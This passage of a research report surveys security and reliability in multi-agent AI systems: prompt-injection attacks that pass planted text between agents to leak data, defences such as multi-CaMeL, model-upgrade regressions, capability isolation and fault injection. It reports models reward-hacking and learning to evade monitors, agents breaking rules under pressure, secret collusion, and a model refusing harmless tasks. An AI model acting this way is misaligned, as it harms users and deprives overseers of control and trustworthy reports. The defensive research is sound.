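The orchestrator's program then inserted the summary into its request to the notification agent. An agent in such a system treats its caller as its user, so the notification agent's planning model treated the whole request, including the planted text, as trusted instructions. It wrote a program that sent the summary to Julie and also emailed it to the outside address.

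Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. Data that one agent handles as untrusted reaches the next agent as an instruction, and the record of where it came from is lost on the way. This can happen without any agent breaking its own rules. Yang and colleagues identify a recurring fault in multi-agent systems, in which origin, purpose or scope is lost along a chain of delegation because each handoff can look valid to the agent that receives it.

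Removing the notification agent's email tool would have stopped this particular leak. But some attacks need only the permissions that the user's task requires. In one MultiAgentDojo test, the user wanted to send two people feedback on their websites. Text planted on the sites made the Slack agent also send a suspicious link to a third person. The Slack agent mentioned the link in its report to the orchestrator, but the orchestrator's program ended by sending the user a message written in advance, which mentioned only the feedback.

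Protecting agents individually does stop attacks that have to change a specialist's own plan. *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) describes one such attack, which starts with text planted in a public table of employee data. When someone with access to the private records asks an ordinary question, the database agent reads the planted text and fetches everyone's social security numbers. Its answer then leads the orchestrator to have another agent email the numbers to the attacker. Access controls do not prevent this, because the person asking is entitled to see the numbers. Of the five models tested, only Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every version of the attack.

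When Peters-Gill and colleagues protected each agent with CaMeL, this attack failed in all five trials. The database agent's planning model had chosen its queries before the planted text appeared, so the text could not add a query for private data. Five trials are too few to estimate how often the attack would succeed.

### Why the guarantee does not carry over to the system

Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove that the failure does not depend on one badly written program. They describe a system as M = (A, H, T):

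- A is the set of agents
- H is the hierarchy, a tree that shows which agent can call which
- T is the set of tools that the agents hold between them.

They claim that a multi-agent system with at least two agents and at least one tool that returns untrusted data does not have control-flow integrity, even if each of its agents does.

The proof assumes that agents have two ordinary abilities: given a suitable instruction, they can call any of their tools and report the result, and they can use the result of one call in the next. Calling another agent counts as calling a tool.

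A multi-agent system that includes an agent with a tool that returns untrusted data, such as a web agent, violates the definition of control-flow integrity whether or not that agent can call others. If the web agent can call another agent, some instruction will make it read a page and include the contents in its request, so the other agent's plan depends on untrusted data. If the web agent cannot call other agents, some other agent must be able to call it. That agent can ask for the page and then call the web agent again with the page's text in the request, so the web agent's second plan depends on untrusted data.

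The proof shows that at least one unsafe request exists, but not how common such requests are or whether a particular model would obey the planted text. Its assumptions are hard to avoid, though, because agents work together by passing on what they have found. A company could restrict them to a few fixed messages, like the message sorter's five labels, but then nobody could ask the system to summarise a document and send it to a colleague.

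*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system. One such threat is secret collusion, which an observer may be unable to detect even by reading every message. Schroeder de Witt also co-wrote *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, so the two works are not independent, but the proof and the applicant experiment do not rely on the broader argument.

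### Separate channels for instructions and data

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits every call from one agent to another into a message in ordinary language and a set of named values. The receiving agent's planning model reads the message but cannot read the values, which the agent's program fetches by name as it runs.

In the website example, the orchestrator would instruct the Slack agent to send the provided content to the provided recipient. The recipient's name and the feedback text would be passed separately as values. The Slack agent's planning model can write a program from that instruction without receiving anything from a website.

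The interpreter enforces the division by refusing any call whose message depends on a tool's output. When a value moves to another agent, the interpreter also keeps the record of where it came from and who may read it. A policy against sending applicants' details to outsiders can then work in the notification agent. Without that record, the agent would have treated the details as part of its user's request.

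This restores control-flow integrity for the whole system. The top agent bases its plan only on the user's request and other trusted information, and every agent below it bases its plan on a message that contains no tool output. The system's overall plan combines these individual plans, so planted text has no influence on it.

The table gives the share of the 949 attacks that succeeded on MultiAgentDojo.

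| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| **Average** | **12.9%** | **0.2%** | **0.0%** |

Across the five models, these percentages correspond to about 610 successful attacks without CaMeL and nine when each agent used CaMeL. All nine involved boundary laundering. Protecting the agents individually therefore provided almost all of the measured benefit, but it could not guarantee security. In most tests the planted text either never reached another planning model or did not change its plan. An attacker who knew about the weakness might succeed more often by choosing tasks in which one agent must quote outside text to another.

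Multi-CaMeL still leaves an attacker some influence over the data. In a successful run of the website task, the orchestrator took one person's email address from her website and had the Slack agent invite that address to the company's workspace. Anyone able to edit the website could have substituted their own address. Control-flow integrity would not have prevented this, because sending an invitation was part of the plan, but a policy on who may receive invitations could have.

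The interpreter also inherits a known flaw from CaMeL. When untrusted data determines which branch of a program runs, the interpreter can leave values affected by that choice marked as trusted. The argument for multi-CaMeL assumes these marks are correct.

The guarantee covers only systems in which each agent has a single caller. In the many systems where agents talk as equals or write to a shared memory, the interpreter has no single handoff to check. Shared memory also makes a faulty component harder to replace. Yang and colleagues note that planted text can remain in memories, files and newly created agents after someone removes its source. An operator who switches off a hijacked specialist therefore still has to find those copies and withdraw any access the specialist passed on.

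### The cost in completed tasks

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured how dividing the tools affects task completion on MultiAgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks and on AssetOpsBench, a set of tasks about industrial equipment. In AssetOpsBench, an orchestrator directs four specialists. One task is to identify which sensors on a cooling machine could reveal an overheating compressor. They excluded 29 AssetOpsBench tasks that no agent could complete, mostly because the data did not exist, which left 112. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

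| Model | AssetOpsBench, no CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL | MultiAgentDojo, no CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4 | 67.0 | 67.9 | 69.1 | 53.6 | 52.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5 | 82.1 | 79.5 | 86.6 | 73.2 | 66.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2 | 64.3 | 48.2 | 78.4 | 38.1 | 24.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9 | 55.4 | 50.9 | 76.3 | 42.3 | 26.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 64.3 | 20.5 | 26.8 | 27.8 | 13.4 | 7.2 |

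On AssetOpsBench, using CaMeL in each agent reduced completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2 points on average and 0.85 points for those two.

Individual models varied widely around these averages. GPT-4.1 lost a further 16 points with Multi-CaMeL, while Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite did slightly better with it, probably by chance. With individual protection, Claude Fable 5 lost 21.4 points, which is about average, whereas GPT-5.5 lost only 5.4. Peters-Gill and colleagues suggest that more capable models handle the restrictions better. The results fit that overall, but the strongest pair's loss is small largely because of GPT-5.5.

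Moving from individual protection to multi-CaMeL caused a larger drop on MultiAgentDojo, averaging 8.7 points. Claude Fable 5's results there are hard to interpret because it refused many of the harmless tasks, perhaps because the benchmark resembles a security test. On the 45 tasks without refusals, its completion rate fell from 91.1% to 84.4% with individual protection, and multi-CaMeL did not reduce it further.

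Most of the losses occurred because the planning model has to write its whole program before seeing any data. An ordinary agent can call another tool after an unexpected result, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already includes a branch for that result. The planning model also needs a description of each tool's output format, so the researchers added one to every tool. In some AssetOpsBench runs, a specialist could not find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead, which the orchestrator's program used without checking.

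A completed task may also be less useful than it appears. In the multi-CaMeL run of the website task, the orchestrator's planning model wrote the feedback before any agent had opened the sites. It praised one site's clean design and informative content. Apart from the planted text, that site contained only a sentence naming its owner and an email address. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the task as completed, but the user had asked for an opinion of the websites, and no model had evaluated them.

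### GPT-5.5's perfect score

Even without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks. Multi-CaMeL therefore had no successful attacks to prevent, and it reduced the model's completion of MultiAgentDojo's harmless tasks by 20.6 points. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune, because an attacker who adapts to a model may succeed where the benchmark's attacks fail.

They cite the public competition that Muruaga also used as evidence, in which no model resisted every attack. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe the competition in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* The 464 participants tried to make agents do something harmful, usually without revealing it in the final answer to the user. Participants could see the conversation and revise their attacks after each attempt. This made attacks easier than they would be in most real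 conditions, since an outsider rarely sees a user's conversation with an agent.

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) provides more direct evidence about GPT-5.5. It describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models by trying a prompt, observing the response and improving the prompt. This attacker broke nearly every model it trained against, up to and including GPT-5.5. In a copy of the competition's test environment, it found a successful attack on the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers.

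OpenAI then used these attacks to train GPT-5.6, which became much more resistant. But TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks hidden in the material agents read still succeeded about 3% to 4% of the time, depending on the version.

Results also depend heavily on the choice of test. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), 58.1% of indirect attacks succeeded against GPT-5.4 with one set of agent software, and 9.5% succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 with another. Subtracting GPT-5.5's zero from that 58.1% would not give a reliable estimate of progress between versions. Yang and colleagues found that studies reporting an attack success rate often count different events, such as a single message that takes effect or a whole run that ends in harm.

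Multi-CaMeL's guarantee holds however persuasive the planted text is, because the planning models never read it. That is its main advantage for a company already using a resistant model. With multi-CaMeL, GPT-4.1 blocked every attack in the benchmark but completed only 24.7% of the harmless tasks. GPT-5.5 also blocked every attack, and completed 86.6% of the harmless tasks without CaMeL and 66.0% with the full protection. For a company using GPT-4.1, these results favour changing the model first.

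## Swapping one part of a system or a model

A newer model that replaces GPT-4.1 may fail at tasks GPT-4.1 did well, and other components may depend on how GPT-4.1 behaves. Replaceable components limit damage only if an operator can replace one without breaking the others.

### When a better component makes the system worse

This problem predates products built on language models. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) studies systems in which an upstream machine-learning model passes its output to a downstream one. In a self-defeating improvement, a new upstream model does its own task better but makes a downstream model worse, even after developers retrain the downstream model on the new output.

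To explain how this happens, they divide the downstream model's error into three parts. L(w) is the average error of the downstream model the developers trained, and L* is the lowest error any system could achieve. The errors of two hypothetical models fall between these. w† is the best possible downstream model that works from the current upstream output, and wₕ is the best one of the type the developers chose, such as a simple linear classifier.

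**L(w) − L\* = [L(w†) − L\*] + [L(wₕ) − L(w†)] + [L(w) − L(wₕ)]**

- The first bracket is the upstream error. It grows when the upstream output lacks information that the downstream task needs.
- The second is the approximation error. It grows when the information is there but this type of downstream model is too simple to use it.
- The third is the estimation error. It grows when the model could use the information but the developers have too few examples to train it well.

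An upstream model can improve on its own test and still increase any of the three.

Wu and colleagues demonstrated this with a system that a self-driving car might use. An upstream model compares images from two side-by-side cameras and estimates how far each point shifts from one image to the other. Nearby objects shift more, so the system can convert the shifts into distances and build a three-dimensional map. Two downstream models then detect cars and pedestrians.

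The old upstream model had learned to minimize errors in distance. The new one had learned to minimize errors in the shift, which was also how the researchers scored it, and its average error was 1.21, compared with 1.28 for the old model. The researchers retrained the downstream models, using two detector designs, and scored how well they located objects in three dimensions, with higher scores being better.

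| Task | Detector | Old upstream model | New upstream model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 |
| Cars | Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 |
| Pedestrians | Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 |
| Pedestrians | Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 |

The upstream error probably made the car detectors worse. The new model was more accurate within 20 metres but less accurate beyond that, and most of the cars were far away.

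The pedestrian test counted only people within 20 metres, so the new map should have helped. But the detectors had also trained on distant pedestrians, whose outlines were now noisier. When the researchers trained them only on nearby pedestrians, both designs did better with the new map than with the old one. Retraining in the usual way had not been enough, and the researchers had to work out which training examples to leave out. Even then, Point-RCNN scored 34.20, about the same as before the upgrade.

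An upgrade can also do harm by making two upstream models more alike. If a new version of one starts making the same mistakes as the other, the downstream model can no longer use one to correct those mistakes in the other.

### Negative flips

A negative flip is a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. An average score hides these cases because it combines them with the cases that the new version fixes.

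Suppose a company tests a new message sorter on 1,000 customer messages, and accuracy rises from 80% to 85%.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| **Old version wrong** | 90 | 110 | 200 |
| **Total** | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

The new version fixes 90 messages (9%) and breaks 40 (4%), a net gain of five percentage points. But one in 20 of the messages that used to reach the right queue no longer does. Those 40 mistakes may also do more harm than the old ones did. If staff know the old sorter mishandles complaints in German, they check those by hand, but nobody is checking for the new mistakes. The upgrade does more harm than good if a new mistake is, on average, more than 2.25 times as harmful as one that was fixed (90 ÷ 40).

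Returning to the old sorter would reverse the table, repairing 40 messages and breaking 90. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) reports this effect in systems that use a language model to judge whether a document answers a search query. Rolling back a successful upgrade caused substantially more regressions than the upgrade had.

Negative flips are hard to count because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. If both versions answer a question correctly 90% of the time, a single comparison has a 9% chance (0.9 × 0.1) of showing the old one right and the new one wrong, even though they are equally accurate on that question.

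Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, asked three OpenAI models the same 900 questions 50 times each. They counted a question as reliably worse if the share of correct answers fell by at least 20 percentage points and a statistical test indicated that chance was an unlikely explanation. When they shuffled the answers between versions, they found essentially no changes using this rule.

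| Upgrade | Subject | Change in average score (points) | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

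Every upgrade made the answers to some questions reliably worse, even when the average score rose. These rates are probably higher than in everyday use, because Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models had room to change. Questions that every version always answers correctly would produce no flips.

A company that runs each test once would miss many of these changes. Across all their comparisons, including a direct upgrade from GPT-5.4 to Sol, Xu and Wu found 202 reliable regressions. When they drew one answer per test at random from each version, only 87 of the 202 appeared as a right answer turning wrong. Another 88 answers also turned from right to wrong but were not reliable regressions.

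### Changing the model inside an agent

Developers write an agent's prompts for a particular model. *AI Assurance* (2026) compares a prompt to a specification that a new model may interpret differently, for example by following an instruction more strictly, so developers should retest every prompt when they change models. They cannot avoid retesting by keeping the old model indefinitely, because providers retire versions within 12 to 18 months of general release. Once a version is retired, developers can't roll back to it either.

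Upgrading a model causes more regressions with some prompts than with others. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* compared two prompts that ask a model to judge search results. For nearly every family of models, the prompt with a detailed rubric led to many more regressions than the simpler one.

In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent keeps following rules when only its model changes. They gave three open models the same character description, the same rules and the same memories of resisting pressure to cut corners. Each agent then made decisions in 12 regulated fields, sometimes with a manager urging it to break a rule.

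The agent complied with the rules in 97.1% of cases using Gemma, 94.5% using DeepSeek and 93.8% using GLM. Replacing Gemma with GLM would about double the share of decisions that break a rule, from 2.9% to 6.2%. The difference between DeepSeek and GLM could be due to chance.

The written character and memories raised Gemma's compliance by 5.8 percentage points but had no measurable effect on the other two models. An operator who had tested the character and memories on Gemma might wrongly expect them to protect the agent after a swap. A note saying that the model had changed and that the agent should stick to its principles made no clear difference either.

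The test has to examine what the agent does, because asking the agents about their intentions would not have revealed any of this. Before each scenario, Kang and colleagues asked the agent how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, and a separate model rated every answer as a strong or absolute commitment to the rules.

Stored memories can also cause trouble when an agent's model is replaced. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) compared several memory formats and found that condensed notes may lose information that a new model cannot reconstruct. According to Kang and colleagues' summary, records with fixed fields transferred reliably, while accuracy with condensed notes shifted by 9 to 13 points depending on the direction of the swap. A company that expects to change models should therefore keep the original records, even if its agent normally reads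 a summary.

### What contracts and regression suites can guarantee

An interface contract defines what a component accepts and returns. For example, the message sorter is limited to five labels. Ordinary code can enforce that limit whichever model the sorter uses, but it cannot ensure that the label is correct.

Developers can specify much more in a contract for conventional software than in one for a machine-learning component. Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021) give the example of a tax calculator in *Feature Interactions on Steroids*. Each part has a right answer for every input, so correcting one part should never make the whole less correct, although it may expose mistakes elsewhere. Developers use machine learning for tasks such as describing a picture because they cannot write down what makes every answer right.

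Correcting one component's mistake can lead to a new error in the final output, as happened in an image-captioning system from earlier research. One model lists the objects in a picture, a second writes possible sentences and a third picks the best. For a picture of a teddy bear with glasses and a keyboard, the first model wrongly listed a computer, and the caption was "A teddy bear sitting on top of a computer." When researchers corrected the list, the new caption included a person who was not in the picture, even though all three components exchanged data in the agreed format throughout.

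A contract can still prevent some regressions. On Xu and Wu's instruction-following test, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 under strict marking, but only 0.04 points below it when small differences in format didn't count. A company whose software needs an exact format would notice the whole drop, but could avoid much of it by adding code that fixes the format of the model's output before passing it on.

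A regression suite is a collection of saved cases that developers rerun after each change. It can show that a known fault has not returned, and repeated runs can show how often each case succeeds, but it provides much weaker evidence about other cases. Even if 300 independent, representative cases all pass, the true failure rate could be about 1%, because a system with that rate would pass all 300 about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At 10,000 messages a day, that rate would mean about 100 mistakes a day. The suite also has to test the whole system, since the upstream model in Wu and colleagues' experiment passed its own test.

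Regression suites can make a swap much faster. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes how the software company Tursio runs a set of tests on the new model, rewrites the prompts for the tasks that fail and repeats this until everything passes. It then tests the new model on its current workload and returns to the first step if anything fails. Tursio's first change of model took a couple of months, but this method cut that to a couple of weeks. That is quick for a planned upgrade but far too slow when a model is doing harm, so a company needs to test its spare model in advance.

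Model developers can also try to prevent negative flips. Xu and Wu cite a 2024 method by Echterhoff and colleagues that trains a new version to stay compatible with its predecessor. *Beyond Learning* (2026) proposes restoring lost abilities by transplanting inner layers between models, assuming that a given task depends mostly on a few layers. Ordinary training doesn't ensure that abilities are divided this way, and the GPT-4o update of April 2025 was so hard to separate into parts because its training changes had been merged. Some researchers therefore design models with divided abilities from the start.

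### FlexOlmo's removable experts

Many language models contain alternative sub-networks called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each piece of text. Developers usually train the experts together, so removing one can damage the rest. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and several universities showed in *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) that different organisations can train experts separately and combine them later.

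Each organisation starts with the same public model, which has 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). It copies the parts that will become its expert and trains the copy on its own data, with the public model running alongside. The public model stays frozen, so the expert has to learn to work with it. Experts that work with the same frozen model also work reasonably well with one another. Each organisation also trains a short list of numbers that the router uses to identify the kind of text that suits its expert. Adding or removing an expert means adding or removing its weights and this list.

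The full version combines the public model with seven experts, for news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit posts. It has 37 billion parameters and uses 20 billion at a time. It averaged 52.4 on 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model alone.

Training against the frozen model raised the average score of a smaller version with four experts from 38.8 to 46.7. The separation also lowered performance. After some extra training of the router, the smaller version scored 47.8, while a conventional model with access to all the same data scored 51.5, though it used twice as much computing power. With the same computing power as the smaller version and half the data, the conventional model scored 46.3.

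When the researchers removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news but changed little on unrelated tasks. This is good evidence that an operator can remove one expert without disturbing the others. Because no other expert trained on the news data, removing this one also removes what the model learned from that data. The optional router training weakens that guarantee slightly, because it uses public documents chosen to resemble each organisation's private data.

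However, removing the data does not necessarily remove the ability. The public model, trained without the news collection, still scored 76.0 on news writing, compared with 80.7 for the full model. Leaving out the news expert would therefore do very little to prevent a model from writing fake news.

An expert's training data can leak while the expert is in use. The researchers gave the model the beginning of each of 10,000 documents from the mathematics data and let it try ten times to continue each one. It reproduced the text almost exactly for 0.7% of the documents. The rate was 1.6% for the mathematics expert's model alone. The public model had never seen the data but still had a rate of 0.1%, so some of the matches were predictable text.

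FlexOlmo's experts are therefore nearly isolated from one another during training, but not in use, because the model combines the outputs of several experts for each piece of text. A faulty or malicious expert supplied by one organisation could affect any answer for which the router selected it, and no permission check separates it from the other experts. The operator could remove it cleanly, but only after noticing the fault.

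### Confining a capability to removable parameters

FlexOlmo separates data by owner. Other researchers try to separate a dangerous subject from everything else in a single training run, so they can delete it afterwards. The usual alternative, data filtering, removes texts on the subject before training. Filtering works badly when the labels are wrong, because the model learns from every dangerous text the filter misses.

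Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserve a small part of the network for the unwanted subject. In their larger experiment, this was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units in each layer. Training then depends on the label of each text:

- a text on the unwanted subject changes only the reserved part
- a text that is clearly about something else trains the network with the reserved part switched off
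- an uncertain text can change everything.

At the end, the developers set the reserved part to zero. The method can work even when some labels are missing because of an effect called absorption. Once the reserved part has started to specialize, unlabelled texts on the same subject mostly change that part too.

To measure this leakage, the researchers trained a model of 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, then removed its ability in Spanish. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens (pieces of words), had no label. After the removal, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage was therefore 965,000 ÷ 144 million, or about 0.7%, compared with 100% by definition for data filtering. It stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and larger models leaked less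 than smaller ones.

They also removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. Restoring the knowledge through further training took 92 million tokens of biology text, the same as for a model trained on strictly filtered data. When a standard method was used to suppress the knowledge in a finished model, restoring it took only 13 million tokens. The new method made training about 5% to 6% less efficient, and it would not stop a user from pasting the missing information into a prompt.

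*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several removable modules and to models with up to 5 billion parameters. Its method, GRAM, adds separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp to a shared core. A developer can switch on any combination of the four modules, so one training run produces 16 versions of the model. The developer could, for example, limit the virology module to approved laboratories.

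A score of 0.6 on virology means that a version of the model predicts virology text as well as an ordinary model did after 60% of its training. When half of the training text had no labels, removing all the modules left an average score of 0.60 on the four subjects, compared with 0.85 for data filtering. Lower scores are better here, but 0.60 is still far from zero. Some of the remaining score comes from general knowledge of language, which helps in predicting any text.

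The separation is a matter of degree because Roland and colleagues deliberately let some specialist text change the shared core. In tests on children's stories, they varied how often this happened, and better isolation made the modules less useful. When specialist text never changed the core, the model scored 0.69 on removed topics and 0.88 on topics it was meant to keep. When specialist text always changed the core, the scores rose to 0.89 and 1.04.

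Switching a module on can also reduce the core's performance. When the developers trained the core on general text with the modules always off, it scored 0.98 alone but 0.87 with a module on. Training it with a random module switched on about half the time brought both scores to around 0.93. As with FlexOlmo, the parts worked together because the developers had trained them to, and the core lost some performance as a result.

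No one has shown that either method can isolate a capability in a leading commercial model. Both teams mainly measured how well their models predict text, which only indirectly shows whether someone could use them to do harm. Roland and colleagues also did not test whether the separation survives the later training that turns such a model into an assistant.

Later training can produce unwanted behaviour as well as unwanted knowledge. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method to models that learn to cheat on their tasks for a higher reward. A monitor flags the cheating it recognizes, and training on those attempts changes only a removable part of the model. In tests on models with up to 8 billion parameters, deleting that part greatly reduced cheating, including kinds the monitor could not detect. When the flagged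 attempts were penalized instead, the models learned to cheat in ways the monitor missed.

The method can fail if the undetected cheating is too different from the detected kind, and deleting the part sometimes removes useful skills too. It also needs a monitor that detects at least some of the bad behaviour. To use it on the GPT-4o update of April 2025, OpenAI would first have needed a way to flag flattering answers.

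## One faulty agent in a team, and many agents on one model

Until someone replaces a faulty part, the other parts have to work with whatever it sends them. Researchers study this with fault injection, deliberately breaking one part of a working system and measuring the effect on the result. Two such studies of agent teams reached different conclusions about which kind of team copes best, mainly because one put the fault in an agent and the other put it in a message.

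### One agent that makes mistakes

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, tested six existing systems, two for each of three structures:

- in a chain, each agent hands its work to the next, for example from an analyst to a coder to a tester
- in a flat team, the agents talk back and forth as equals
- in a hierarchy, several agents work on the task and one above them decides, like a judge listening to two debaters.

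The teams wrote programs, solved trick questions in arithmetic, translated sentences and judged which of two texts was better. In each run one agent was faulty, and the others did not know it. The researchers either rewrote that agent's instructions to make it produce errors that were hard to spot, or intercepted its messages and corrupted about a fifth of the lines.

The average score, out of 100, fell by 5.5 points in hierarchies, 10.5 in flat teams and 23.7 in chains. The hierarchy figure is uncertain because the paper's conclusion gives larger drops (12.1% and 9.2% for the two methods). But the three structures ranked in the same order with both methods and both models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

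Huang and colleagues credit the supervisor, which sees several agents' answers to the same question and can reject a bad one. In the chains, only the faulty agent wrote the program, so the tester had no second version to compare it with. The six systems also differ in size and instructions, so structure may not explain the whole gap.

The faulty agent in the hierarchies was always a worker. In two of the other systems, the researchers also tested a faulty agent that assigns tasks, which did more harm. One simulated software company scored 26.8 on programming with a faulty engineer and 22.0 with a faulty product manager. A faulty supervisor would probably remove much of a hierarchy's advantage.

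Checking the agents' work helped. One chain's programming score fell from 76.2 to 43.3 when its coder had faulty instructions. The score rose back to 75.0 after the researchers told every agent to challenge the others' work and added an inspector to correct all messages. However, they had planted these errors in work the model could usually do correctly, so the test did not show how well an inspector catches the model's own mistakes.

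### One message that goes missing

In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) left the agents unchanged but dropped, delayed, shortened or altered their messages, or replaced them with old ones, in 100 tasks that included web browsing, software repair and office work.

Their chain has a planner, a worker that gathers evidence, a verifier that checks it and an agent that makes the final decision. The flat team adds a second route to this chain, taking the evidence straight from the worker to the deciding agent. The hierarchy has one supervisor and one worker. In matched runs with a mixture of faults, the chain failed 94.6% of the time, the hierarchy 94.7% and the flat team 32.1%.

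Nearly all of the flat team's advantage came from faults in the handover of evidence. When the message carrying the evidence was lost, the flat team succeeded about 66.5 percentage points more often than either of the other teams. When an earlier message was lost, such as the request to the worker, the teams' success rates differed by less than one point, because both routes depended on the missing information.

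Some teams recovered from a lost message by looking up data again. In 110 runs of website administration tasks, the chain or hierarchy lost a message containing the result of a tool call. In 82 of them the worker later obtained another table of data, and 74 of those runs succeeded. The 28 runs in which the worker obtained no other table all failed.

The two studies use the same names for different structures:

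| Structure | Huang and colleagues, one faulty agent | Fall in score | Zhou and colleagues, one faulty message | Runs that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | One agent for each step | 23.7 points | One route for the evidence | 94.6% |
| Flat | Agents talk as equals | 10.5 points | A chain with a second route | 32.1% |
| Hierarchy | A supervisor compares several agents' work | 5.5 points | A supervisor with one worker | 94.7% |

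Huang and colleagues' hierarchies had a spare answer, and Zhou and colleagues' flat team had a spare route for messages. Neither backup would have helped much in the other study, because a second route delivers a faulty worker's wrong answer twice, and a supervisor with one worker has nothing to fall back on if that worker's message is lost. A company therefore has to decide which fault to prepare for before it chooses a structure.

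A spare route also has to avoid the fault. When Zhou and colleagues corrupted the evidence on every route, the flat team failed in all 18 runs. When messages were lost or damaged, switching to another model rescued only 0.2% to 4.5% of failed runs, while switching to the flat structure rescued 19.3% to 27.0%.

### Failures without a warning

Zhou and colleagues call a failure silent when the team carries on after the fault with no immediate sign of trouble and then fails the task. Of the failures with complete records, 20.7% were silent. Losing the evidence message altogether never caused a silent failure, but when a message arrived with part of its content missing, 76.2% of the resulting failures were silent.

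In one run, the verifier received a message that lacked three required pieces of evidence. The message was otherwise in order, so the verifier accepted it and the team gave its answer. The answer was correct, but the run counted as a failure because the evidence did not support it. A user could not have told this answer from a properly checked one.

The second route hardly reduced silent failures, which occurred in 17.6% of runs with the chain and 16.6% with the flat team. The flat team had far fewer visible failures, so silent ones made up 51.6% of its failures, compared with 18.6% of the chain's. An operator who adds a second route will see far fewer errors and may start to trust the system too much.

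Silent errors also spread between agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how one agent accepts another's mistake as valid input and builds on it, so the consequences often grow with each step. Planted instructions spread between specialists in much the same way, but silent errors can spread without an attack. The risk is higher when agents exchange free text, when no agent keeps track of the overall goal, and when all the agents run on the same model and share its blind spots.

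Zhou and colleagues tried checking each message for the required evidence and fetching the evidence again if the check failed. In a small test, this raised the success rate with incomplete messages from 55.6% to 100%. Normal runs needed no extra fetching. Resending corrupted evidence did not help because the copy had the same error, so the worker had to go back to the source.

### Three checkers with one blind spot

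A second checker can also repeat the first one's mistakes. Suppose three checkers each miss 10% of faults. If they fail independently, all three miss only 0.1% of faults (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), so 10 out of 10,000 get through. If they always miss the same faults, 1,000 get through, and the second and third checkers add nothing.

Even a small overlap removes most of the benefit. Suppose all three checkers share a blind spot that contains 1% of faults. Each checker still misses 10% of all faults, and outside the blind spot they fail independently. All three then miss about 1.07% of faults, or 107 out of 10,000. More checkers of the same kind could catch the 7 faults outside the blind spot, but they would still miss the 100 inside it.

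*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) puts the chance of accepting bad work as a product:

**chance of accepting bad work = chance that the worker is wrong × chance that the checker accepts that error**

The second factor has to be measured on the worker's actual errors, because a checker that catches 90% of faults in a general test may catch a much smaller share of the faults its own model produces. Drexler's plan to have AI systems check one another depended on this factor being low.

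### Independently written programs

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program, all the versions run in parallel, and the system uses the majority's output. Knight and Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every program had to pass 200 tests, and the researchers then ran them all on a million more.

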